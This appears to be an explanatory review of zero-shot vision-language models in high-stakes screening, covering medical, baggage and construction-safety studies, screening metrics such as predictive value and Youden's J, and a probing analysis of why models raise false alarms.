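# Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models in High-Stakes Screening: Reliability Limits and the Effect of In-Context Examples

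## What is a zero-shot vision-language model, and what does screening ask of it?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text or with a score. For example, a user can show it a chest X-ray and ask whether there is a nodule. Researchers call this zero-shot use when the model has had no training on the task and the prompt (the text and images a user supplies) gives instructions but no labelled examples. Screening means going through a large number of cases, most of them normal, to find the few that need a closer look. It looks like a natural use for these models because much of it relies on images, such as mammograms, retinal photographs, luggage X-rays and building-site camera footage.

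Most of the published evidence is medical, and most of it comes from models at least one generation older than those of December 2026. A score therefore means little without the model's version and a date. The basic ways these models arrive at an answer have changed less, and the arithmetic of screening has not changed.

### Models that compare an image with text

OpenAI's CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. The task was to match each image to its text within a batch of 32,768 pairs. Training moved the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched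 pairs further apart, as measured by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings).

The model uses the same skill to classify images. The user writes each candidate class as a short text, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder embeds each text, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the model computes how similar the picture is to each text. A softmax function converts these similarity scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model picks the most probable class. On ImageNet, a standard test of everyday object recognition, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy. This matched ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, none of which CLIP had used.

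The text acts as the classifier, so its wording affects accuracy. Putting the class name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." added 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, and averaging over 80 such sentences added another 3.5. CLIP was weak on several specialised tasks, including detecting tumours in lymph node tissue. Radford and colleagues were unsure how meaningful the tumour result was, because almost no human could do that task without practice either.

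Medical versions soon followed. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) introduced CheXzero, which started from CLIP's weights and was trained further on 377,110 chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. A chest X-ray can show several conditions at once, but a softmax across disease names would raise the probability of one only by lowering the others. CheXzero therefore scores each condition separately. For atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), it compares the image with "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis", applies the softmax to those two similarities, and uses the value for "atelectasis" as the probability that the condition is present.

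Other teams have extended the approach to three-dimensional CT scans, where phrasing again affected performance. In *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025), short prompts performed substantially worse than long, report-style ones until the researchers added a training objective to correct for this. The two-encoder design remains common in radiography. Guerrero-Tamayo, Oleagordia-Ruiz and Garcia-Zapirain (2026) found it in seven of the 16 studies they reviewed in *Vision-language zero-shot models for radiographic image classification*.

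### Models that write an answer

A generative vision-language model passes the image to a language model, which then writes text. One example is Google's MedGemma, whose design is described in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). The 4-billion-parameter version has an image encoder called MedSigLIP, which is related to CLIP's and trained on medical images. The encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports that it turns the image into 256 image tokens. Tokens are the units a language model reads and writes, usually words or pieces of words. The language model takes the image tokens and the question's tokens and produces its answer one token at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4o also takes images and writes text, but OpenAI has not disclosed its architecture or image encoder.

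The simplest way to get a yes or no from such a model is to ask for one and read the reply. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, used this method for construction safety. The question was whether the visible worker was inside the excavator's operating zone or close enough to be struck, and the answer had to be exactly one word, HAZARD or SAFE.

A one-word reply hides how close the call was. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a researcher with access to those probabilities can turn them into a score. Zhou's score is the log-odds of the two answers:

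S = log P(HAZARD) − log P(SAFE)

A score of zero means the two words are equally likely, and anything above zero counts as HAZARD. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, splits HAZARD into three tokens (HA, Z and ARD), so Zhou added the log-probabilities of all three. The label from that model's score matched its freely written answer on 702 of 710 images.

Other papers use simpler methods. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as its score. *Melange* (2026), a benchmark for visual bias, takes the more probable of "Yes" and "yes" and compares its probability with a threshold, does the same for "no", and leaves the question unanswered if neither reaches the threshold. The prompts in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage is generated text and need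 not match the token probabilities.

MedSigLIP can also work alone, as CLIP does, so the two designs can be compared directly. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested MedSigLIP alone and the full MedGemma-4B on four sets of photographs, giving both the same skin disease names. MedSigLIP was more accurate on every set, by 10.26 percentage points on average. On a set of neglected tropical diseases from West Africa, its accuracy was 26.53%, compared with 13.35% for MedGemma-4B. Both accuracies are low, and results from a 4-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about large commercial ones. Still, the result suggests that information can be present in the image embedding and fail to reach the written answer.

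### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned use

In few-shot prompting, the user puts a small number of labelled cases, called in-context examples, in the prompt before the case to be judged. Each example consists of an image, a question and the right answer. The examples affect only the response to that prompt and don't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on labelled cases. A linear probe is a lighter form of training that leaves the encoder unchanged and fits a small statistical classifier to its embeddings. A fine-tuned model can perform far better than the same model used zero-shot. On a test of tissue-patch classification, Google's team raised MedGemma 4B's F1 score from 32.8 to 94.5 out of 100 by fine-tuning it. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical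 Report* (2026) warns against deploying the successor model without clinical fine-tuning.

Published work uses the term "zero-shot" more loosely than the definition above. The Google team reports that MedGemma 4B, with a zero-shot prompt, graded diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale with 64.9% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model from 2025, scored 27.7%. But MedGemma's training data included 199,258 labelled retinal photographs from EyePACS, the source of the test images, so its developers had trained it on the task even though its prompt contained no examples. Gemini's score is probably the better guide to what a general-purpose model of that date could do when given only a prompt.

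### How screening differs from diagnosis

The same test is often used for both screening and diagnosis, and the difference is context, according to *Screening and Diagnostic Testing*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University. A mammogram is diagnostic when a woman has it to investigate a lump she has found, and it is screening when she has no symptoms and is answering a routine invitation. The World Health Organization's guide *Screening programmes* (2020) quotes the classic 1968 account by Wilson and Jungner, in which screening tests sort apparently well people who probably have a disease from those who probably do not. A positive screening result is a reason for further tests. The British guidance *NHS screening explained* compares the process to a sieve.

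Most screening results are negative. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) estimates that thousands of people are screened for roughly every one examined in a programme limited to people with symptoms. Building sites have a similar imbalance, at least in the pictures researchers have collected. Of the 10,013 photographs in ConstructionSite-10k, the collection Zhou drew on, 70 (0.7%) are labelled as showing a worker inside an excavator's operating radius.

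The targets also tend to be hard to see. In people without symptoms, screening looks for early disease or its precursors, which are often small, so image resolution can itself limit detection. CheXzero shrinks every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, and Tiu and colleagues proposed using larger images in future work to help detect smaller abnormalities.

A miss and a false alarm do different kinds of damage. Someone with a false negative result may ignore later symptoms and be diagnosed late. Someone with a false positive has unnecessary investigations. WHO lists a perforated bowel after a colonoscopy among the possible complications, along with anxiety that for some people lasts three years or more. False positives also take up appointments that people with symptoms are waiting for. Even a correct positive result can do harm if it leads to treatment of a disease that would never have caused trouble.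 WHO cites a British estimate that, for every 1,000 women aged 50 to 70 invited to breast screening every three years, 4 have their lives saved and 13 are diagnosed with a cancer that would not have harmed them. On a building site, a miss can mean a death, while a false alarm interrupts work and, if frequent, gives people a reason to ignore the alarms.

### Measuring a screening test

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the test flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it clears. Prevalence is the share of all screened cases that have the condition. None of these tells a person with a positive result how worried to be. The measure for that is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really have the condition, and it depends on the other three:

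positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

As an invented example, suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the condition, using a model with 88% sensitivity and 63% specificity. Of the 100 people with the condition, the model finds 88 and misses 12. Of the 9,900 without it, the model wrongly flags 37%, or 3,663 people. In total, 88 of the 3,751 people flagged have the condition, a positive predictive value of about 2.3%. The table adds two variations, one with better specificity and one with the same model on a test set in which half the cases are positive.

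| Invented example: 10,000 people, sensitivity 88% | Prevalence 1%, specificity 63% | Prevalence 1%, specificity 90% | Prevalence 50%, specificity 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Found | 88 | 88 | 4,400 |
| Missed | 12 | 12 | 600 |
| False alarms | 3,663 | 990 | 1,850 |
| Positive predictive value | 2.3% | 8.2% | 70.4% |

With a rare condition, specificity affects the positive predictive value far more than sensitivity does. Raising specificity to 90% cuts the false alarms to 990 and lifts the value to about 8.2%, while raising sensitivity to 100% with specificity still at 63% would lift it only to 2.7%. Researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, as Zhou did with 355 of each. On such a set, as the last column shows, most of a model's alarms can be right even though nearly all of them would be wrong in the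 field. Accuracy is misleading too, because it can make a model look worse than a useless test. The model in the first column is right about 63% of the time, whereas a "test" that cleared everybody would be right 99% of the time and find no cases.

When a model gives a score, its sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold at which the score becomes a flag, and someone has to choose that threshold. The threshold, together with the resulting sensitivity and specificity, is called the operating point. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. WHO notes that some programmes accept many false positives in order to miss very few cases, then use a second, more specific test to rule out the false positives. A model that answers in one word also has an operating point, at which HAZARD becomes more probable than SAFE, but nobody chose it with the consequences of error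 in mind.

Discrimination, by contrast, is how well the scores separate cases with the condition from cases without it, regardless of the threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. In the CT work above, two models for two-dimensional images scored between 0.488 and 0.502 on chest scans, which is about chance level.

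A model can discriminate and still be useless at its default threshold. InternVL3.5-8B, the other model in Zhou's experiment, wrote HAZARD for all 710 images, giving it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Yet when Zhou compared two versions of the same scene, one with the worker near the excavator and one with the worker far away, the near version got the higher hazard score in 73% of the pairs. The scores therefore carried some information about distance that the written answers did not. CheXzero had a mean AUROC of 0.889 across five conditions without any labelled training cases, but to turn its scores into yes-or-no decisions, its developers needed expert labels on a separate set of X-rays to choose a threshold for each condition. Any zero-shot model that has to meet a set level of sensitivity probably needs labelled cases for the same purpose.

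Youden's J summarises an operating point as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It runs from −1 to 1, and *ChatGPT-Enhanced ROC Analysis (CERA)* describes zero as no better than random selection. InternVL3.5's J in Zhou's test is exactly zero. The invented model, with a sensitivity of 88%, has a J of 0.51 at 63% specificity and 0.78 at 90%. J weights sensitivity and specificity equally, but they are rarely equally important in screening. If the model instead had 63% sensitivity and 88% specificity, J would still be 0.51, but the programme would miss 37 people instead of 12 and raise 1,188 false alarms instead of 3,663. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

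For this reason, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) prioritises discrimination, calibration (whether stated probabilities match actual rates) and clinical utility, and treats how serious an error is as dependent on the particular decision. It also criticises F1 because that score ignores the cases a model correctly clears, which are most of the cases in screening. F1 is still one of the most common metrics in papers on vision-language models, including Google's on MedGemma, but without more data readers can't use it to work out how many healthy people a programme would call back.

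### Why people want zero-shot models for this work

Expert labels are expensive. Tiu and colleagues calculate that labelling even 1% of the images in each of three well-known chest X-ray collections would take between 1,000 and 2,243 labels. Screening makes the shortage of labels worse because, as Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Medical Vision-Language Models*, it produces many images but few annotations of disease. A model that needs no labelled training cases could in principle be used in a clinic that has never assembled a dataset.

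A conventional classifier can report only the conditions its developers labelled. With a zero-shot model, the user can name a new target in the prompt, which is why Zou and colleagues see a use for such models in emerging infections and rare diseases. However, the model may not be able to find the target. Tiu and colleagues tested CheXzero on 57 findings in an X-ray collection from another country, none of which had labels in training. The AUROC was at least 0.7 for 38 findings, including 6 with at least 0.9, and below 0.7 for the other 19. They also caution that the method cannot be expected to work for a condition the training reports never mention, and that is a real obstacle for rare and new diseases.

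The third attraction is that these models work in ordinary language. Older systems for construction safety detect the worker and the machine, estimate the distance between them and apply a hand-written rule. According to Zhou, engineers must design each rule, train each detector on annotated site images and calibrate each threshold to the camera. A generative model can take the safety rule as a sentence and explain its answer in another, so a site manager could change what the system looks for without hiring anyone.

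Guerrero-Tamayo and colleagues report that clinical adoption has nonetheless been limited. Of the 16 radiography studies they reviewed, nine are from 2024 and only three are from 2025, and they suggest this may be because the method ran into practical difficulties. That inference seems weak, since their search left out preprints and stopped in mid-November 2025.

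## How well do these models detect findings without examples?

In published tests, general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 mostly did badly, and on some tasks they did no better than chance. This is easy to overlook because a model can do badly overall and still score well on sensitivity or specificity, the two usual measures. One model flags nearly everything, which can give it high sensitivity, while another misses nearly everything but can still have high specificity.

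### Chest findings that go unreported

In a study published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* on August 5, 2026, Mizuho Nishio and colleagues at Kobe University tested how well six models detect lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. The team used 247 chest radiographs from a Japanese database. A single nodule, confirmed by CT and 17.3 mm across on average, appeared in 154 of them, and the other 93 showed none. According to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*, five models received a generic request for a "concise report", and the sixth, CheXpert Plus, received no text prompt. Two radiologists read each output and decided whether it reported a nodule.

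| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 27.3% | 71.0% | −0.02 |
| RadVLM | 11.0% | 100% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.8% | 88.2% | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 93.5% | 0.00 |
| MedGemma-4B | 5.2% | 100% | 0.05 |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.6% | 95.7% | −0.04 |

LLaVA-Rad has the highest sensitivity, but its J is about zero because it reported a nodule in 27% of the patients who had one and in 29% of those who didn't. GPT-4o-mini reported nodules in 6.5% of both groups, so its specificity of 93.5% doesn't show that it can tell them apart. The slightly negative J values are within what chance would produce with so few radiographs.

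RadVLM and MedGemma are the exceptions, since they reported nodules only in patients who had them. But they did so in only 17 and 8 of 154 cases, respectively, according to the study's preprint, *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs*. Their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, because they were tested on only 93 normal radiographs. If RadVLM had that rate and 1% of the people screened had a nodule, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

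The study's main weakness is the prompt, which never mentioned nodules. A report that said nothing about a nodule counted as a miss, so the team measured whether the models would mention one without being asked. DQBM's *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules*, a notice from the Zurich group that took part, confirms that nobody optimised the prompts. The models were also small or old. GPT-4o-mini is a cheap commercial model from 2024, and the MedGemma and Qwen models have only 4 and 8 billion parameters. The team had no human readers or dedicated nodule-detection software for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from how hard the images were. Difficulty clearly played some part, since the preprint reports the highest detection rates for obvious nodules.

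Evidence on another chest condition suggests that a direct question would not have fixed the problem, at least for models of that period. For *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026), radiologists in Türkiye submitted 10,675 radiographs to GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Pro in October and November 2025. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. The prompt named the condition and required a single-character answer, 1 if it was present or strongly suspected and 0 if it was absent.

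All three models had a specificity above 0.90. Their sensitivity ranged from 0.16 to 0.36, depending on the model and the size of the pneumothorax, and even the best model missed almost two-thirds of the large ones. Gemini 2 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, 0.79, but labeling every radiograph negative would have scored 0.78. Its positive results were still somewhat informative, since its accuracy and its specificity of 0.95 together imply a sensitivity of about 0.23 and a Youden's J of about 0.18. A positive result might help a clinician move an urgent case up the queue, but the model's sensitivity is far too low to rule out a pneumothorax.

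The pneumothorax paper cites an earlier study by Ostrovsky where ChatGPT reached a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.89 on a subgroup of 200 patients. The images, the prompt or the model version could each explain why the two papers' results differ. The pneumothorax paper also cites an external validation of purpose-built networks, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98 at several hospitals, which suggests that pneumothorax is usually detectable on a plain radiograph.

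### Opposite errors, same lack of discrimination

Results on wrist fractures show that general models are not simply too cautious about reporting disease, though chest radiographs might suggest they are. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) tested autumn 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the wrist X-rays of 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. In August and September 2025, the team prompted each model for a yes or no on each image, a confidence score and boxes around any fractures. A child counted as positive if the model flagged any of that child's images.

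For comparison, the researchers trained a convolutional neural network, an older type of image classifier, on X-rays from the other 5,091 children in the same collection. They deliberately chose a simple network, Inception v3, and shrank its input images to 299 by 299 pixels, while the general models received the images at their original resolution.

| Model | Fractures flagged (of 500) | Normal wrists flagged (of 500) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
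|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 427 | 428 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 150 | 0.29 | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 201 | 155 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trained network | 374 | 53 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than random guessing. GPT-4o caught 85% of the fractures, but randomly labeling 86% of wrists as fractured would have done as well. Claude cleared 70% of the normal wrists, but randomly labeling 30% of wrists as fractured would have matched its performance. It would therefore be a mistake for a hospital to choose GPT-4o to avoid missed fractures or Claude to avoid unnecessary follow-up.

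When J is zero, sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity), so the two cancel in the formula for positive predictive value, which then equals the prevalence. A flag therefore doesn't change a child's chance of having a fracture. Half the children in this test had fractures, and about half the flags from GPT-4o (49.9%) and Claude (49.2%) were correct. If 1% had fractures, about 1% of the flags would be correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly better than chance, but its J of 0.09 was far below the trained network's 0.64.

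A better threshold on the models' stated confidence probably wouldn't have helped. When Haupt and colleagues used that confidence as a score for each image, the AUROCs were 0.49 for GPT-4o and Claude and 0.52 for Gemini, which gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Because the models did no better on single images, the rule for combining a child's images is also unlikely to have caused the poor results. The team didn't have the models' token probabilities, which might still have carried some information, as they did in Zhou's construction experiment.

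Two further results suggest that most of the flags had little to do with the fractures. First, a detector that responds to the injury should find obvious fractures more often than subtle ones. The trained network found 96% of displaced or complete fractures but only 72% of the subtle buckle fractures that made up most of the sample. GPT-4o's sensitivity stayed near 85% for every type, and Claude missed three-quarters of the displaced fractures. Second, the boxes were usually in the wrong place. Researchers score a box by dividing the area it shares with the expert's box by the total area the two cover, and usually require at least 0.5. No model reached that score on more than 0.6% of the images with fractures, so even when GPT-4o correctly flagged a fracture, it rarely located it.

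The trained network had one advantage over the general models in this comparison, because it learned from the same hospital's images. Haupt and colleagues say they set out to measure the size of the gap, not to find out whether there was one. They also used a single prompt with no labelled examples. They doubt that examples would fix the errors in the boxes, which they attribute to the vision encoders, but they didn't test this. All three models are outdated by December 2026. The study is better evidence about how to read paired sensitivity and specificity figures than about what a current model can do.

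A model's tendency to flag or clear images on one task may not hold on another. GPT-4o flagged 86% of the wrist images, but when another team asked it directly about pneumothorax, it cleared more than 90% of the normal chest images and missed most of the collapsed lungs.

### How much medical training helps

Specialised training does much to solve the problem, but only for some findings. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from five medically trained models with those radiologists had written at a Seoul emergency department. The 478 patients had fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest radiograph and a CT scan on the same day. The CT served as the reference standard, and a separate program extracted the findings from each report. Because of their medical training, the models are zero-shot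 only in the loose sense.

The table gives sensitivity followed by specificity, in per cent, for four of the 15 findings.

| Source of report | Lung opacity | Pleural effusion | Enlarged heart | Nodule or mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 60.7 / 85.1 | 43.1 / 97.5 | 21.3 / 98.3 | 20.5 / 97.0 |
| AIRead | 77.8 / 70.6 | 68.3 / 92.0 | 86.7 / 77.9 | 36.6 / 87.4 |
| MedGemma | 76.7 / 47.5 | 71.8 / 75.0 | 73.3 / 81.1 | 26.8 / 82.8 |
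| MedVersa | 39.3 / 86.9 | 48.0 / 97.1 | 69.3 / 87.3 | 3.6 / 98.4 |
| MAIRA-2 | 51.4 / 82.8 | 43.6 / 91.3 | 72.0 / 85.6 | 7.1 / 98.1 |
| Lingshu | 16.3 / 89.1 | 21.3 / 90.2 | 86.7 / 61.5 | 0.9 / 99.5 |

A model's performance on one finding is a poor guide to its performance on another. Lingshu, from Alibaba, reported an enlarged heart in 65 of the 75 patients who had one, as many as any other model. But it reported a nodule or mass in only one patient out of 112 and missed all nine cases of pneumothorax. MedVersa, from Harvard, did better than Lingshu on lung opacity and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) but found only four of the nodules and masses. A single average score for chest X-ray interpretation would hide these differences.

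Some of the differences may come from writing style. The median MedGemma report was 275 words, compared with five for the radiologists' reports. A model that lists many possibilities will name more right and wrong ones, and MedGemma reported lung opacity in more than half of the patients who didn't have it. Report length may also help explain why MedGemma found 26.8% of the nodules and masses in Seoul but only 5.2% of the nodules in the Kobe test, where the prompt asked for a concise report. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

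Three thoracic radiologists, who didn't know the source of each report, judged 5.3% of AIRead's reports to contain an unacceptable and clinically significant error, compared with 13.9% of reports written by radiologists and between 16.8% and 43.0% for the other models. This is the strongest result here for a vision-language model, but it needs some discounting because the data come from one hospital and Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, is among the study's affiliations. A national doctors' strike increased the radiologists' workload during part of the period, which may have made their reports worse than usual, but some of them may also have seen the CT before finalising their reports, which would have helped them.

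Radiologists' reports also missed most nodules and masses, mentioning only 20.5% of those that CT revealed. CT shows things that a plain radiograph cannot, and Lim and colleagues counted non-calcified nodules as small as 4 mm, so low sensitivity against CT does not always reflect a weakness in the model. However, the Kobe nodules were much larger on average, and the difficulty of seeing nodules on a radiograph does not explain why models reported them just as often in people without nodules.

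These results come from patients ill enough to go to an emergency department, only 16.3% of whom had a normal CT, so they don't measure screening performance. In a healthier population, a specificity like MedGemma's 47.5% for lung opacity would produce far more false alarms for every true finding.

### Baggage X-rays

Baggage scans are even further from the photographs that general models mostly learn from. In a photograph, the nearest object hides whatever is behind it. In an X-ray, every object in the path of the beam affects the same pixel. Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *OneFocus*, a paper introducing a model for baggage inspection, set out the physics for two overlapping objects:

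brightness = I₀ × e^−(φ₁ + φ₂)

I₀ is the strength of the beam, and φ₁ and φ₂ measure how much each object absorbs. A knife under a laptop therefore appears as a darker shape merged with the laptop. The colours are artificial and indicate the type of material. Wen and colleagues argue that existing vision-language models don't explicitly account for these properties.

For *STING-BEE*, Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) packed and scanned bags to create 46,642 captioned images covering threats from scissors to 3D-printed guns and explosives. The packing, scanning and labelling took about 3,109 hours. They fine-tuned a model, also called STING-BEE, on these images and tested it against general models on three other collections from different scanners. The models had to pick the threats in each scan from a list.

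CLIP had an F1 score of 2.8 out of 100, LLaVA 1.5 had 7.4, and MiniGPT-v2, the best general model, had 18.5. STING-BEE reached 34.7. It was built largely from LLaVA 1.5's components, so the rise from 7.4 to 34.7 roughly measures what the training added. Locating the threat was harder. Even when Velayudhan and colleagues required an overlap of only 0.25 between the predicted and true boxes, STING-BEE was right 21.5% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the best general model. Conventional detectors trained on the same images were right at most 8.6% of the time, so a change of scanner is a problem for trained systems too.

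The F1 scores don't measure how many harmless bags STING-BEE would hold up. Only 949 of the 46,642 scans in its training collection, about 2%, contain no threat, whereas most bags at an airport are harmless. The paper shows GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro missing a blade in one scan and a 3D-printed gun in another. These two examples were hand-picked, and the models are now several generations old, so they illustrate the problem at the time but don't provide an error rate.

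*Superpowering Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors for X-ray Vision* (Garcia-Fernandez, Vaquero and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAXO, which adapts detectors that find objects by name without changing their weights. Such a detector proposes regions of the image, turns each region into an embedding and compares it with the embedding of a word such as "knife". The match fails on X-rays because the detector learned what "knife" looks like from photographs. RAXO replaces the word's embedding with embeddings of sample X-ray images of knives, so that the detector compares images with images. It also discards regions that resemble the background or don't match one class clearly better than the others.

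If no X-ray samples exist for an object, RAXO downloads ordinary photographs of it and recolours them to imitate how its material looks in a scan. Average precision measures, from 0 to 100, how accurately a detector labels objects and places boxes around them. Across six baggage collections, the recoloured photographs raised the average precision of a detector called Grounding DINO only slightly, from 10.2 to 11.8. With real X-ray samples for a fifth of the object classes it scored 15.1, and with samples for every class it scored 27.2.

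Only the first two scores are zero-shot, because the real samples serve as labelled examples. Few such examples are needed. On one collection, a single X-ray image per class raised the score by 6.5 points, and the benefit levelled off at about 30 images. The gain was smallest on PIDray, where the score rose from 10.9 to 16.5. PIDray concentrates on deliberately hidden items, the case that matters most to airport security.

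More recent general models interpret baggage scans better than those in the STING-BEE comparison. In *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?*, Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,594 questions about pairs of scans showing the same bag from above and from the side. GPT-4o answered 47.0% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.6% and Qwen3-VL-235B 58.8%. The Qwen score may be inflated, because that model generated the image descriptions the researchers used to build the questions. STING-BEE, which was trained on single views, scored 23.8%. Its base model, LLaVA 1.5, scored 15.4%, so the baggage training probably helped, but by much less than switching to a newer general model did.

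Specialised training still helped after that progress. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen3-VL-8B on 44,019 baggage questions, which raised its score from 53.5% to 65.4%, above every larger model they tested. The questions cover the number, position and overlap of items such as phones, laptops and bottles, but no guns or knives. The scores therefore measure how well a model understands a scan, not how many weapons it would catch.

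## Why do they raise false alarms and miss what is in the image?

A vision-language model can give a wrong answer for three reasons. It may not register an object in the image. It may register the objects but not how they relate, such as how far apart they are. Or it may register both, but a learned prior, meaning an expectation from its training data, outweighs what the image shows. Zhou gives these three explanations for false alarms about excavators, and they apply equally well to medical images. Accuracy can't distinguish them because all three produce the same wrong answer, but they lead to different predictions and need different fixes.

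| Failure | What it predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Weak internal traces of the worker or the machine, and mostly missed hazards | A better image encoder or higher resolution |
| Relation | Clear traces of both objects but not of the distance between them, and a score that does not respond consistently when the worker moves | Training data about spatial relations, or a separate geometric module |
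| Decision | Clear traces of the objects and the distance, and a score that moves the right way but stays on the wrong side of the threshold | Recalibration, or making the answer depend on the encoded distance |

### The excavator experiment

Ordinary site photographs make these hard to tell apart, because pictures of workers in danger also differ from pictures of safe workers in viewpoint, crowding and background. In the November 2026 study, Zhou therefore used software to make pairs of edited photographs. The software cut one worker out of a scene, erased everyone else, and pasted the worker back near the excavator in one version and far from it in the other, on roughly the same strip of ground. After manual screening, 355 pairs remained. The far workers stood a median of 2.2 machine sizes from the excavator, compared with 0.8 for the near ones.

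InternVL3.5-8B answered HAZARD for every scene. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered HAZARD for 84.5% of the near scenes and 74.1% of the far ones. Distance made little difference to Qwen's false alarms. It still flagged 66% of the most distant quarter of the far scenes, where the worker was at least 3.5 machine sizes away. However, its underlying score did respond to distance and was higher for the near version in 79% of pairs.

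Zhou trained linear probes on each model's activations (the numbers it computes between the input and the answer) to predict whether the worker was near or far. Zhou tested each probe on scenes left out of its training, so memorizing scenes could not improve its results. The probes separated near from far with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the models' own hazard scores. Both models' activations therefore contained more information about distance than their answers reflected.

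The evidence that the models perceived the images correctly is weaker. Probes detected workers and excavators almost perfectly, but in a separate set of unedited photographs. When Zhou asked Qwen about the edited images, it confirmed the excavator in 98% of them and the worker in only 62%. Zhou argues that missed workers can't explain the false alarms, because missing the worker would not lead a model to answer HAZARD. This seems right for Qwen, which rarely raised an alarm once the worker had been erased.

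### When the prior outweighs the evidence

Zhou breaks the hazard score S into three parts:

S = b + Δr + ε

Here r is 0 for a far worker and 1 for a near one. The offset b is the average score of the far scenes, Δ is the average rise when the same worker moves close, and ε is the remaining variation between images, which averages zero. Because the threshold is zero, the model clears a far scene only if b + ε is negative. Zhou calls the ratio b/Δ the prior dominance index. At 1 or above, the offset adds at least as much to the score as moving the worker close does.

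In an invented example with b = 2 and Δ = 1, the index is 2. In scene A, ε is +0.8, so the far version scores 2.8 and the near version 3.8. In scene B, ε is −0.8, so the scores are 1.2 and 2.2. The near version scores higher in both scenes, but all four images score above zero and are flagged. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would clear both versions of B and neither version of A. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because A's safe far version (2.8) scores higher than B's dangerous near version (2.2).

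For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62, giving an index of 1.1. For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ was 1.03, giving an index of 7.8. InternVL encoded the distance better than Qwen but still made worse decisions because its offset was much larger.

Erasing the worker showed that Qwen's offset came mostly from the presence of a worker and an excavator in the same picture. Qwen wrote HAZARD for 11% of scenes with no worker, 76% with the worker far away and 85% with the worker near. Adding a distant worker raised its score by 1.48, and moving that worker into the danger zone added only another 0.62. In InternVL, adding the worker also had about three times the effect of moving the worker close. But InternVL had already flagged every scene with no worker, so an excavator and a question about hazards were enough for it to flag a scene.

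Zhou then looked for a repair that would work better than moving the threshold. Disabling individual neurons or groups of attention heads (the components that pass information between parts of the input) did not, but shifting Qwen's internal state did. Whenever the distance probe indicated a far worker, Zhou shifted that state away from a direction associated with high hazard scores. This gave a specificity of 0.58 at a sensitivity of 0.78, whereas moving the threshold to reach the same sensitivity gave a specificity of 0.36. The same method changed none of InternVL's answers. It also needs a probe trained on labelled pairs, so the repaired system is no longer zero-shot. The probe alone had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the repaired model, so an engineer who had such a probe would have little reason to use the model for the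 final answer.

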